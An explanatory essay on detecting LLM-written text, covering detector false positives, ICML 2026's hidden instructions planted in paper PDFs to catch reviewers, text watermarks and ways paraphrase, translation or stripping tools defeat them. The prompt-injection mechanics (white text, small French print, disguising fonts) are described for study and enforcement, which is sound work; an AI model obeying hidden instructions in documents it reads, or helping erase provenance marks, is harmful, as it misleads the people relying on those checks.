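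The makers of a trained classifier can avoid this fault by including second-language writing among the human examples. Emi and Spero wrote in 2024 that Pangram was not biased against non-native speakers. Pangram Labs later said that version 3.3 had reduced false positives on non-native English, so earlier versions evidently made more of these errors. Both claims come from the company. The main outside tests do not settle whether Pangram is biased, because Epoch AI chose well-known authors and Jabarian and Imas sorted their passages by genre, not by the writer's first language.

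Translated text is another risk for these writers. Pangram Labs reported a slight rise in false positives with version 3.3 on human writing translated with Google Translate. A court or software project that accepts translations should run the detector on the original, if the detector supports that language.

Institutions with old archives can measure the bias themselves. A university could take essays that its overseas students and other students wrote before 2022, run them through the detector it plans to use, and compare how often each group is flagged. If the detector flags 8 of 1,000 essays by overseas students and 1 of 1,000 by the others, the university has learned more about its own risk than it could from any general test.

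### Short passages and mixed texts

Suppose a 5,000-word story contains one 20-word sentence written by an LLM. The LLM wrote 0.4% of the story, so a detector that judges the whole text will almost certainly label it human-written. That label describes the story accurately overall, but it is useless for enforcing the jury's rule if the rule forbids even one such sentence.

The jury could instead test every sentence separately. A story of that length might have 350 sentences. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human sentences, and its errors are independent, an honest author has a 97% chance of at least one false flag. Even at 0.1% the chance is 30%.

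Those rates are optimistic for single sentences. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate on passages of under 50 words was 1.9% for Amazon reviews, 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and zero for news and blogs. Pangram Labs (2026) set a minimum of 75 words for version 3.1, which divides longer texts into sections and labels each one. That version would not accept a 20-word sentence alone, and in a longer text it would label the sentence together with the author's own words around it.

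Detectors can also flag human text that an LLM has only lightly edited. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) asked five LLMs to polish 300 human texts, with changes ranging from "extremely minor" to major, and ran 12 detectors on the roughly 14,700 resulting samples. When Llama-2-7B, an older model, made extremely minor changes, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts and GPTZero flagged 65%. Some detectors hardly distinguished minor polishing from major. One flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing.

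Whether these flags are false positives depends on the rule. Many of the writers would have done nothing wrong under a rule that allows light editing, but if the rule forbids any LLM wording, the detectors would have been right to flag any text in which the LLM had replaced a phrase. The researchers asked for minor changes, but weaker models may have made larger ones.

The detectors in that study mostly classified text as either human or AI. In *EditLens* (2025), Thai, Emi and colleagues, most of whom worked for Pangram's maker, introduced a detector that estimates how much an LLM has changed a text. They distinguish two kinds of mixed writing. In the first, a person writes one paragraph and an LLM writes the next, so each sentence has one author and a detector can look for the boundary. In the second, an LLM rephrases a person's paragraph throughout. The ideas and some of the words are still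 the person's, so labelling each sentence "human" or "AI" makes little sense.

To train EditLens for the second kind, the researchers took human texts from before 2022 and had LLMs edit them, using 303 instructions. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original and trained the program to estimate that distance from the edited version alone. It correctly classified 90% of test texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for an older version of Pangram. When the researchers applied nine of Grammarly's standard commands to human texts, the texts edited with "Fix any mistakes" got the lowest scores, and those edited with commands to summarise or add detail got the highest.

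For a rule that allows light editing, this works better than a two-way verdict, but it misclassifies one text in ten, which is too many to justify punishing anyone. The researchers also counted the smallest edits as human, since no program could detect an added comma. The distance also doesn't measure how much an edit matters, since a one-word change that reverses a sentence's meaning would add very little to the score of a whole essay.

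A single score also doesn't show where the changes are. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates, word by word, how widely and how heavily an LLM has edited a text, then multiplies the two. Suppose an LLM completely rewrote a tenth of one essay and changed all of another by a tenth. Both score 0.1, although the first contains whole LLM-written paragraphs and the second may contain only small corrections. A jury that forbids LLM-written sentences would need the word-level estimates to treat the two essays differently.

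Edited text is still the hardest kind for the newest detectors to recognise. In the 860-document sample that Desai and colleagues used, the leading general-purpose models detected 77 to 81% of the texts in which an LLM had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. These included very lightly edited texts, and in one collection the lightest version changed only about 2% of the words. The researchers didn't score Pangram on these texts because it is designed to ignore edits below a certain size. A text that Pangram labels "human" may therefore contain some LLM wording, so the label is helpful under a rule that permits light editing but misleading under a stricter one.

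*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in LLM-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. The researchers found a consistent style in texts that an LLM had written outright, but not in texts that an LLM had only edited. Words like "notably" are a sign of LLM editing on average, but they don't prove that a particular writer used an LLM, because some people have always liked them.

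### The ceiling on any detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves that no detector's AUROC can exceed a limit that depends on how different LLM text is from human text. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen LLM text higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

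The difference between the two kinds of text is the total variation distance, or TV. Take any set of texts, such as all those containing "notably", and compare how often an LLM and a person produce a text in that set. TV is the largest gap that any set can show. It is 0 if LLMs and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. The theorem is:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

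If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not much better than guessing. If TV is 0.9, it is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.995.

Even the second figure allows for errors, because the detection rate at any threshold can't exceed the false positive rate plus TV. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 91% of LLM texts when TV is 0.9, and at most 21% when TV is 0.2.

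Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as LLMs imitated people better and TV shrank. Their theorem doesn't imply that this will happen, and recent error rates suggest that it hasn't yet for ordinary LLM output. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully LLM-written texts with no false positives, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.97 for texts like those. Models have become far more capable since 2023, but by default they still don't write like people.

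Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit applies to a single text and rises with more text. Suppose 60% of LLM-written reviews and 40% of human ones show a certain stylistic habit, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2. A website with 25 independent reviews from one account can count how many show the habit and attribute them all to an LLM if at least 13 do. It will be right about 85% of the time, whether a person or an LLM wrote the reviews. For all 25 together, TV is 0.69, and the best possible AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.95. A longer text helps in a similar way, because a habit has more chances to appear in it.

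Testing more text works well for a website looking for fake accounts. It helps a court less, because a witness usually makes only one statement. It also assumes that the same source wrote all the text. Adding twenty-four human-written reviews doesn't make one LLM-written review easier to find, and a single LLM-written sentence is harder to find in a longer story.

Readers can also use the definition of AUROC to check vendors' figures. A detector that catches 99.66% of LLM texts and flags 0.0041% of human ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.996. Glickenhaus and colleagues report those two rates for Pangram 4 but an AUROC of 0.9916, so the numbers presumably come from different sets of texts or different scores.

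### Imitated authors and borrowed phrases

The total variation distance (TV) between human and model text shrinks when a model imitates one person instead of writing in its usual style. In 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave models further training on the books of individual well-known authors. Detectors flagged 3% of the passages these models wrote, compared with 97% of those from ordinary chatbots told to imitate the same authors. This is probably the most worrying result for a prize jury, since an entrant with a large body of earlier work could train a model on it and produce new stories that detectors would rarely flag.

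Epoch AI's results support the second of those figures, at least for fiction. It asked ordinary models to imitate the 99 authors in its test, and Pangram missed only 1 of 99 fiction passages, 4 of 99 blog passages and 25 of 99 scientific passages. Across all three genres, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations, but almost none of the passages that the same models wrote in their usual style. Scientific prose may be harder because its conventions leave both people and models less room for their own habits.

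People may also be starting to write more like LLMs. Anyone who reads chatbot answers all day is likely to pick up some of their vocabulary, and LessWrong users have said they picked up terms from conversations with LLMs. A human-only rule still allows a writer to use "notably" after picking it up from Claude, because the writer chose the word.

The tests described above provide little evidence about this, because researchers choose human texts from before LLMs to be sure of their origin, and the writers of those texts had never read a chatbot's prose. The false positive rate on what people write in 2026 could be higher, and measuring it would require new texts from people who wrote under observation. Until someone does that on a large scale, detectors' published error rates describe writers who haven't been exposed to chatbot prose, and such writers are slowly becoming less common.

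### LessWrong's automatic rejection

LessWrong uses software to estimate how much of each new post an LLM wrote, and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold. Its moderators explained the system in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Until March 2026, the site did this mainly to new users' posts, while established users' posts went live without review.

After watching what the software caught for several months, the moderators used the new rule to extend the screening to established users and lower the threshold for everyone. They did not publish the threshold or an error rate. One moderator mentioned Pangram, and another said that the site combines automated systems with human review. A user went through the public list of rejected posts and counted about a dozen in six months that moderators had rejected by hand for LLM writing. Software had made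 the vast majority of the rejections.

That division of labour is reasonable for a forum. An author whose post is mistakenly rejected loses some time and gets annoyed, but can write to the moderators. The software also spares the moderators from reading many obviously generated essays, which current detectors are best at finding.

The change for established users is riskier. They probably break the rule less often than newcomers, so a larger share of the flags on their posts will be mistaken. They are also more likely to submit the text that detectors handle worst, such as a dictated draft that an LLM has tidied. The lower threshold will flag more of these drafts, including some edited lightly enough for the rule to allow.

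LessWrong could find out how often it rejects human writing by running the detector, at the current threshold, over the forum's thousands of posts from before 2022. Many of these are by people who still write there, on the same subjects and in much the same style, so the test would give a false positive rate for the site's own authors. It would not show how many LLM-written sentences are in the posts that pass.

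## Hidden instructions and watermarks

Nobody knows exactly how often a detector will flag an honest writer in 2026. A mark placed in advance avoids this problem. If an institution arranges for an LLM's output to contain a particular phrase, it only has to look for that phrase. If the institution chose the phrase at random, it can also calculate how often an honest writer would use it by coincidence, whatever their style.

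An institution can place such a mark by hiding an instruction in a document it sends out, so that an LLM reads the instruction when somebody uploads the document. A company that runs an LLM can build a watermark into everything the model writes.

### Two phrases in every paper

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden instructions on its reviewers in 2026. It had two policies on LLMs. Policy A banned them, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish a review. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

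In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describe compiling a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drawing two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any LLM to include both phrases in the review. A person inspected every flagged review in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only reporting it.

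They found violations by 506 reviewers in 795 Policy A reviews, about 1% of all the conference's reviews, and deleted those reviews. They also deleted all other reviews by the 51 people who had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and removed those people from the reviewer pool.

The organisers also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of 398 of these reviewers. Every paper must have a nominated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews other people's work in return, and these 398 were the nominees for the rejected papers. The other 108 weren't nominees for any active submission, so no papers were rejected because of them. The organisers initially linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March.

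### The chance of a false match

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance of drawing any particular pair for a given paper was below one in ten billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging an honest reviewer is higher, because an honest review may contain several of the phrases by coincidence. A review with ten of them contains 45 pairs, and the chance that the organisers drew one of those pairs for that paper is about one in 320 million.

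A conference also checks thousands of reviews, which raises the chance of a mistake. The family-wise error rate is the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole set. ICML's organisers put it at 0.0001, or one in 10,000, for all the Policy A reviews together. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If 40,000 honest reviews each contained ten of the phrases, the rate would be at most 40,000 × 45 ÷ 14.4 billion, or about 0.00012.

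The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). One of its four authors, Nihar Shah, was ICML's scientific integrity chair. The researchers tried three kinds of mark: a set opening, a rare technical term in quotation marks, and an invented citation. The citation worked best. For each paper under review, they drew one of 9,999 common American surnames and a year from 2014 to 2024, which gives 109,989 possibilities. The hidden instruction told the LLM to start the review with, for example, "Following Baker et al. (2019), this paper".

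Their proof treats the honest review as fixed and only the draw as random. The reviewer wrote without knowing the draw, so every candidate mark was equally likely to be the right one. If the review contains k of the W candidates, the chance of a false match is k/W. Adding up these chances for all the reviews gives a limit on the family-wise error rate:

family-wise error rate ≤ M / W

M is the total number of candidate marks in all the reviews. The proof requires the organisers to draw the marks at random and honest reviewers to write uninfluenced by the draw. It requires no other assumption about how people write. A test based on style might repeatedly flag the same reviewer for an innocent habit, but with random marks, a reviewer with odd habits gets a new draw for each paper.

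The standard way to control this rate, the Bonferroni correction, can leave the test unable to flag anyone. Suppose organisers check 10,000 reviews for an invented citation and accept a 1% chance of any false flag. M can then be at most 1% of 109,989, or about 1,100. The correction divides that allowance equally, which gives each review 0.11 of a citation, so a review with even one citation exceeds its share.

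Rao and colleagues pool the allowance instead. If the 10,000 reviews together contain no more than 1,100 candidate citations, the organisers can flag every review that contains the citation assigned to its paper. If there are more, they first set aside the reviews with the most candidates, or the candidates that appear most often, until no more than 1,100 remain. They have to do this before looking up which citation was assigned to which paper, or the draw would no longer be independent of the choice of reviews to test. In more than 10,000 reviews, the method produced no false flags.

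### What a match shows and what the test misses

A match shows that an LLM processed the file and that some of its output reached the review. ICML's organisers claim only that the reviewer used an LLM "at some point when composing the review", and they don't judge the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions. The LLM may have written the whole review, or the reviewer may have given it the PDF and a finished draft to polish. Policy A forbade both, so ICML didn't need to distinguish between them. A forum that allows light editing would need to, but it couldn't do so from the two phrases alone.

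The organisers admit that the test is easy to evade, since a reviewer can find and remove the instruction or rewrite the LLM's text. They think it may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload the PDF and paste the output straight into the review. The test also misses reviewers who describe the paper to a chatbot in their own words, because the chatbot never receives the hidden instruction.

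LLMs also don't always follow the instruction. In the organisers' experiments shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had achieved 98.6% with invented citations in white text, but on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than 94% of their marked reviews kept the mark after another LLM had paraphrased them, so a careless reviewer may still be caught after asking a second chatbot to disguise the text.

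Whether a hidden instruction works also depends on how a program reads the PDF. Some programs extract the underlying text, including white letters on a white page. Others read an image of the page, where those letters are invisible. For programs that read images, Rao and colleagues tried an instruction in small print in French. They also made a font that displayed an instruction in the underlying text as a harmless line about the conference.

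ICML's count of 795 reviews is therefore a minimum. If LLMs followed the instruction 80% of the time and nobody deleted the phrases, reviewers under Policy A produced about 990 reviews by uploading the paper to an LLM and pasting its output. The number of reviews written with an LLM's help could be much higher, and a review without the phrases may still be LLM-written.

Hidden instructions work only where the writer has to respond to a file that the institution supplies. A university could put one in an essay question, but a court has no such file to give a witness describing an attack, and a story competition that asks for original work supplies little text that could contain one.

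### Deception, co-authors and assistive use

ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* bans authors from "prompt injection", which means inserting text into a paper to manipulate LLMs, for instance to get a favourable review. The conference can reject all of an author's submissions for it, even if some co-authors didn't know. ICML's organisers then inserted similar text into every paper themselves.

An author's instruction is meant to change the verdict, whereas the organisers' instruction is meant only to leave a trace. The organisers also reply that the reviewers they punished had explicitly agreed not to use LLMs, and that peer review depends on keeping such agreements. That is a good answer to Policy A reviewers, who would never have encountered the instruction if they had kept their word. It is weaker for Policy B reviewers, who were allowed to ask an LLM to explain a paper. Because the organisers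 marked every submitted PDF, these reviewers could have found two irrelevant phrases in the explanation.

Blind reviewers may also come across the instruction without using an LLM, because screen readers generally read out white text. ICML's human check should protect a reviewer who mentions the instruction, but perhaps not one who mistakes it for a request from the conference and follows it. An institution can reduce this risk by announcing that its files may contain hidden text meant for software and that people should ignore it. The announcement might not prevent many detections, since ICML caught 506 people even though its use of hidden instructions was public for almost the entire review period.

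The treatment of co-authors is harder to defend. A student could have a paper rejected because a colleague had pasted in a review of somebody else's work. The organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, had warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that all of a reviewer's papers might be rejected if the reviewer failed in their duties. They justify the duty to review as a return for the reviews that authors receive, and on that view a nominee who breaks the rules has not provided the reviewing expected in return for the paper's own reviews.

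But ICML also requires reviewers to keep everything about the papers they review confidential, so a conscientious co-author had no proper way to check the nominee's reviews. The 108 reviewers who weren't nominees for an active submission had broken the same rule, but no papers were rejected because of them. Barring offending reviewers from the next conference would have been fairer to co-authors, though probably less of a deterrent.

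The third objection is that reviewers who had read the paper, formed their own view and used an LLM only to improve their English lost as much as reviewers who had read nothing. The organisers have a strong answer, because Policy B allowed polishing and nobody who strongly preferred it had to accept Policy A. Other institutions could copy this arrangement by letting writers who need help with wording say so before they start, and holding everyone else to the stricter rule.

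### The favoured-word method

An LLM's operator can mark text without touching anybody's files, because the operator controls the step at which the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed this procedure for each new token:

1. Put the previous token through a fixed formula that turns it into a number, and use that number to start a random number generator.
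2. Use the generator to split the vocabulary into a favoured list and a disfavoured list.
3. Raise the model's score for every favoured token by the same amount, then pick the next token in the usual way.

After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so likely that the adjustment hardly matters. When several words would work equally well, the model picks a favoured one more often than it otherwise would.

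A checker who has the formula can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the model. The checker counts the favoured tokens and calculates a z-score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds its expected value for unmarked text.

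If a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step, a person who doesn't know the lists will use about 100 favoured words in a 200-word passage, counting each word as one token. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. A checker that requires a z-score above 4 will flag the passage only if it has at least 129 favoured words, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000. In an experiment, watermarked passages of 200 tokens contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, for a z-score of 8.4. The test caught 98.4% of them, and most of those it missed had very predictable wording.

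As with ICML's phrases, the false positive rate doesn't depend on the writer's style, so a simple vocabulary shouldn't count against someone writing in a second language. But the calculation assumes each word pair is an independent draw. If a biography repeats "Barack Obama" 60 times and the formula happens to favour "Obama" after "Barack", one coincidence counts 60 times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this by counting each pair once.

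The formula also shows that a watermark does little to help enforce a rule against even a single LLM-written sentence. A 20-word sentence with the same share of favoured words as in the experiment would have 16 of them and a z-score of 2.7, well below 4. The 200-word passage is easy to detect alone, but if someone pastes it into 1,800 words of their own, the whole text will have about 1,060 favoured words out of 2,000 and again a z-score of 2.7. A checker could test each part of the text separately, but would then need a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

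### SynthID-Text

Raising some words' scores slightly changes what the model writes. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, can avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, it uses a secret key and the last few words instead.

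The program chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It draws candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, perhaps "grey", "overcast", "grey" again and "windy". For each round, it uses the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself to compute a 0 or a 1 for each candidate. Candidates meet in pairs, a 1 beats a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The last candidate left goes into the text. A checker with the key recalculates these numbers for every token and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

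The watermark exists only in words that the model chose, so it indicates the source of the wording quite well. Anthropic explains that if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a person's text, it may make too few changes for the mark to register. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, because Claude chose every word. A marked statement may therefore comply with a rule that exempts translation, such as the New South Wales court's. Anthropic also says that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

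### Which models carry a watermark

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. Publishers have a separate duty to label some articles for readers. About 190 organisations, including Google, have signed a voluntary code on how to meet the marking requirement. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) cites SynthID as one of the company's transparency tools.

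Coverage still varies by company and country:

- **Anthropic** marks text from Claude worldwide, and users can't turn the watermark off. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a user changes the settings that control how randomly they pick words.
- **Google** has marked text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, according to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*.
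- **OpenAI** announced on 5 October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere there is no default watermark, though businesses that build on some of its models can switch one on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations".

A witness in London who asks ChatGPT for a draft will therefore probably get unmarked text, while one who asks a current Claude model will get marked text.

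### Who can check for one

Most people who enforce human-only rules can't check for these marks, because the companies don't share the keys needed to detect them. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check their own output. A university could apply, but a prize jury might not qualify. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept its tool off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

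Each key detects only one company's mark. When the European Commission (2026) had marking techniques assessed in May, one criterion was whether a single detector could work for every provider. Nemecek and colleagues found that no shared system existed. They also point out that if a company wrongly identifies a person's text as its model's output, that person can challenge the result only through the company's own tools.

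Outsiders struggle to confirm even that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, ran a published test on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. The test has the model copy a sentence ending in a run of digits, then pick one of four words. If a watermark is active, certain digits should push the choice the same way regardless of the rest of the sentence. This pattern did not appear in any of ten versions of the test.

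One possible explanation is that the watermark skips any context already present in the user's prompt. When Desyatirikov set up a small model to skip such context, the test didn't detect the watermark, even though it was still active. That design would suit a human-only rule, because an LLM would copy out a witness's words without watermarking them. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude works this way.

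A redesigned test found a shift in Fable, but the model had refused some versions of the request more often than others, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. A similar pattern appeared in Sonnet 5 after Anthropic added the watermark to it, but not in Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic also lists as watermarked.

### Short texts, edits and open-weight models

Even an institution with access to a detector will miss a lot of short text. OpenAI's detector found the company's textGrain watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where word choice is more limited. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two smaller models and found the watermark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56 to 59% of 400-token ones. On computer code, their detector was barely better than guessing. It was a simple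 detector, and the versions companies run may do better.

Both sets of figures allow a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a competition with 5,000 honest entrants would wrongly flag about 50 of them, and a stricter setting would miss more watermarked text. The favoured-word experiment did much better at a far stricter setting, probably because it used an older model with less predictable wording and strongly boosted the favoured words.

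Editing weakens the watermark further. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that someone would generally have to change at least a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove their watermark. OpenAI reports that detection of textGrain fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. A person who edits an LLM's draft that much still keeps three quarters of its words, and the result would be LLM-written under most human-only rules.

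Writers can also have a second model paraphrase the text, which substantially weakens a watermark, or have a program translate it, which destroys the watermark, according to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) concludes that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as stripping Claude's watermark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

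Open-weight models leave the largest gap in watermarking. Their developers publish the model files, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. SynthID-Text and the favoured-word method both act when a program picks the next token, and people who run the model themselves choose that program. A novelist who doesn't want a watermark can run the model without one, and no company's detector will find a mark in the text.

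## Deciding a disputed case

Few institutions can check for a watermark or hide a phrase in something the writer will read, so most disputes start with a detector's flag. A flag is weaker evidence than it looks, because if nearly everyone obeys the rule, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest writers than rule-breakers.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose an institution receives 10,000 submissions, and its detector catches 90% of those that break the rule. The table shows the results for three combinations of base rate and false positive rate.

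| | 5% in breach, 0.5% false positives | 1% in breach, 0.5% false positives | 1% in breach, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions in breach | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 500 × 0.9 = 450 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.9 = 90 |
| Honest submissions | 9,500 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Wrong flags | 9,500 × 0.005 = 47.5 | 9,900 × 0.005 = 49.5 | 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 450 ÷ 497.5 = 90% | 90 ÷ 139.5 = 65% | 90 ÷ 288 = 31% |

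When the base rate falls from 5% to 1%, an honest writer's chance of being flagged stays the same, but a flagged writer is less likely to be guilty, because there are fewer rule-breakers to catch and about as many honest writers to flag by mistake. Someone who hears that a detector clears 99.5% of honest texts may conclude that a flagged writer is 99.5% likely to be guilty, when the correct figure at a base rate of 1% is 65%. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy.

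The general formula, with b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The best detectors now have lower measured false positive rates than any in the table. For example, a detector with a rate of 0.03% might catch 90% of breaches. If 1% of 10,000 submissions broke the rule, it would flag 90 rule-breakers and about 3 honest writers, so 97% of its flags would be correct. If only 0.1% broke the rule, it would flag 9 rule-breakers and still flag about 3 honest writers, so 75% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate may also be much higher than the published one at an institution whose writers dictate, translate or use grammar software.

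Institutions usually guess the base rate, but they can estimate it from the share of submissions that the detector flags:

b = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

With 288 flags in 10,000 submissions, a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 90%, the estimated share of submissions that broke the rule is (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. This estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the true rate is 2.5%, the same 288 flags imply that only 0.4% of submissions broke the rule. The institution therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own writers' older texts before it can rely much on the estimate.

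### Why two detectors are not two witnesses

An editor who is unsure about a flag will often try another detector. This would be an excellent check if the two programs made unrelated mistakes. Among the 288 writers flagged above, a second detector with the same error rates would then flag 81 of the 90 rule-breakers but only about 4 of the 198 honest writers, so 95% of the double flags would be correct.

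But companies train their detectors on similar human texts and on output from the same popular LLMs, so the detectors learn to react to the same habits. A writer whose even, formal prose triggers one will probably trigger the other. Suppose the second detector flags half of the 198 honest writers and 95% of the 90 rule-breakers. The editor may take the second flag as proof, but it only raises the share of correct flags from 31% to 46%, or about 86 of 185.

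For the same reason, an opinion adds little if it comes from a colleague who has already seen the detector's score or from a chatbot asked whether the style seems artificial. Scanning more chapters of the same novel may not help either, because a detector that misclassifies one chapter because of the author's habits is likely to misclassify the next.

To support a detector's result, the institution needs evidence that isn't prone to the same errors. A formal style may cause a detector to flag a person's writing, but it doesn't cause anyone to cite a paper that doesn't exist. If a flagged peer review cites a nonexistent paper, that is useful additional evidence that a model wrote the review, though a careless person can also copy a bad reference.

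### What a writer can offer as evidence

A process record, such as drafts, version history or keystroke logs, is evidence of how a text was made. A writer can also answer questions about the text or write something new under supervision.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | How the text changed | An LLM can write a rough draft and ten revisions, while many honest writers overwrite a single file |
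| Version history, saved automatically by a word processor | When each passage appeared, and whether it arrived all at once | Honest writers paste from their own notes, and rule-breakers can retype |
| Keystroke log | Which keys somebody pressed, and when | Composing and copying can produce the same keystrokes |
| File metadata | Which program created or saved a file, and when | Copying or converting a file can change these details, and people can edit them |
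| Supervised writing | How the person writes without help | Stress and time limits make people write worse, and a good writer may still have used an LLM |
| Questioning | Whether the writer knows the text and remembers making it | Honest people forget, and anyone can study an LLM's text beforehand |

Several companies sell software that records typing and revisions for writers who fear an accusation. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, lists Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera. Some of these tools store a timestamped hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A timestamped hash can show that a text existed in a certain form on a certain day, but not where the words came from.

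Even a detailed keystroke log has the same limitation. A person can read a chatbot's story on a phone and type it into a laptop, and every keystroke in the log will be genuine. Max Spero, who runs the company behind Pangram, told WIRED that users can type in AI text word for word or have a program type it for them.

Typing rhythm gives a little more information. People composing text tend to stop, delete and jump back to earlier paragraphs, while people copying it tend to type steadily. But a copyist can pause deliberately, and a novelist typing up a handwritten draft is also copying. As 凤凰网 notes, writers also switch between documents and record voice notes on their phones, so no single program is likely to capture all their work.

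A dated draft can be conclusive if it is old enough. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2019, so it can't have written any sentence that appears in both a chapter from that year and the published book. The writer must not have been able to alter the date, so the date of a friend's received email with the draft attached is much better evidence than the date on the writer's own file.

Comparing drafts can show when a problem entered the text. An investigator can run the same detector on every version, which largely removes the effect of the author's personal style because all the versions share it. If the early versions score as human and the detector flags the text only after a particular round of editing, the investigator can ask who did that editing and with what software. This only works if the drafts are genuine, so the investigator should check a few of them against emails or backups held by someone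 else.

It is better to ask writers about the history of the text than about its content, because anyone who has read a chapter can explain what happens in it. The questioner can ask, for example, "Why did you move the funeral, and what was there before?" and compare the answer with the drafts. Zig's reviewers caught some contributors with follow-up questions. The questioner should let writers consult their notes, since it is normal to forget why you changed a sentence two years ago.

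Supervised writing is most useful where the rule exists to test ability. A university can ask a student to write about the same subject under supervision, then compare the result with the student's other supervised work. Comparing it with the disputed essay would be unfair, since nearly everyone writes worse in an hour than in a month. A supervised essay would be irrelevant to a dispute over a witness statement, and a court can usually question the witness in person.

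### When a writer has no records

Honest writers may have no drafts, so institutions should decide in advance how to treat missing drafts. Suppose 80% of the honest writers among the 288 flagged earlier, and 20% of the rule-breakers, can produce a convincing version history. These percentages are invented for illustration. About 158 honest writers and 18 rule-breakers would then produce one, so the chance that a flagged writer with a convincing history broke the rule would fall from 31% to 10%.

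Of the people who can't produce a history, about 40 are honest and 72 broke the rule. A missing history therefore roughly doubles the probability of a breach, to just under two thirds, but an institution that treated it as proof would punish about 40 honest people.

Missing records count for more if writers knew they had to keep them. A prize jury can ask entrants to keep their drafts until the award, as the model jury declaration does, and can name a free program that saves drafts automatically. Compulsory keystroke logging is harder to justify, because it intrudes on writers' privacy and doesn't show who chose the words. According to 凤凰网, the Authors Guild opposes forcing writers to prove they wrote their own work.

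### Four disputed novels

In 2026, publishers and agents abandoned several novels after accusations of LLM use. The evidence differed in each of the four disputes below, and it never established how much of the book an LLM had written.

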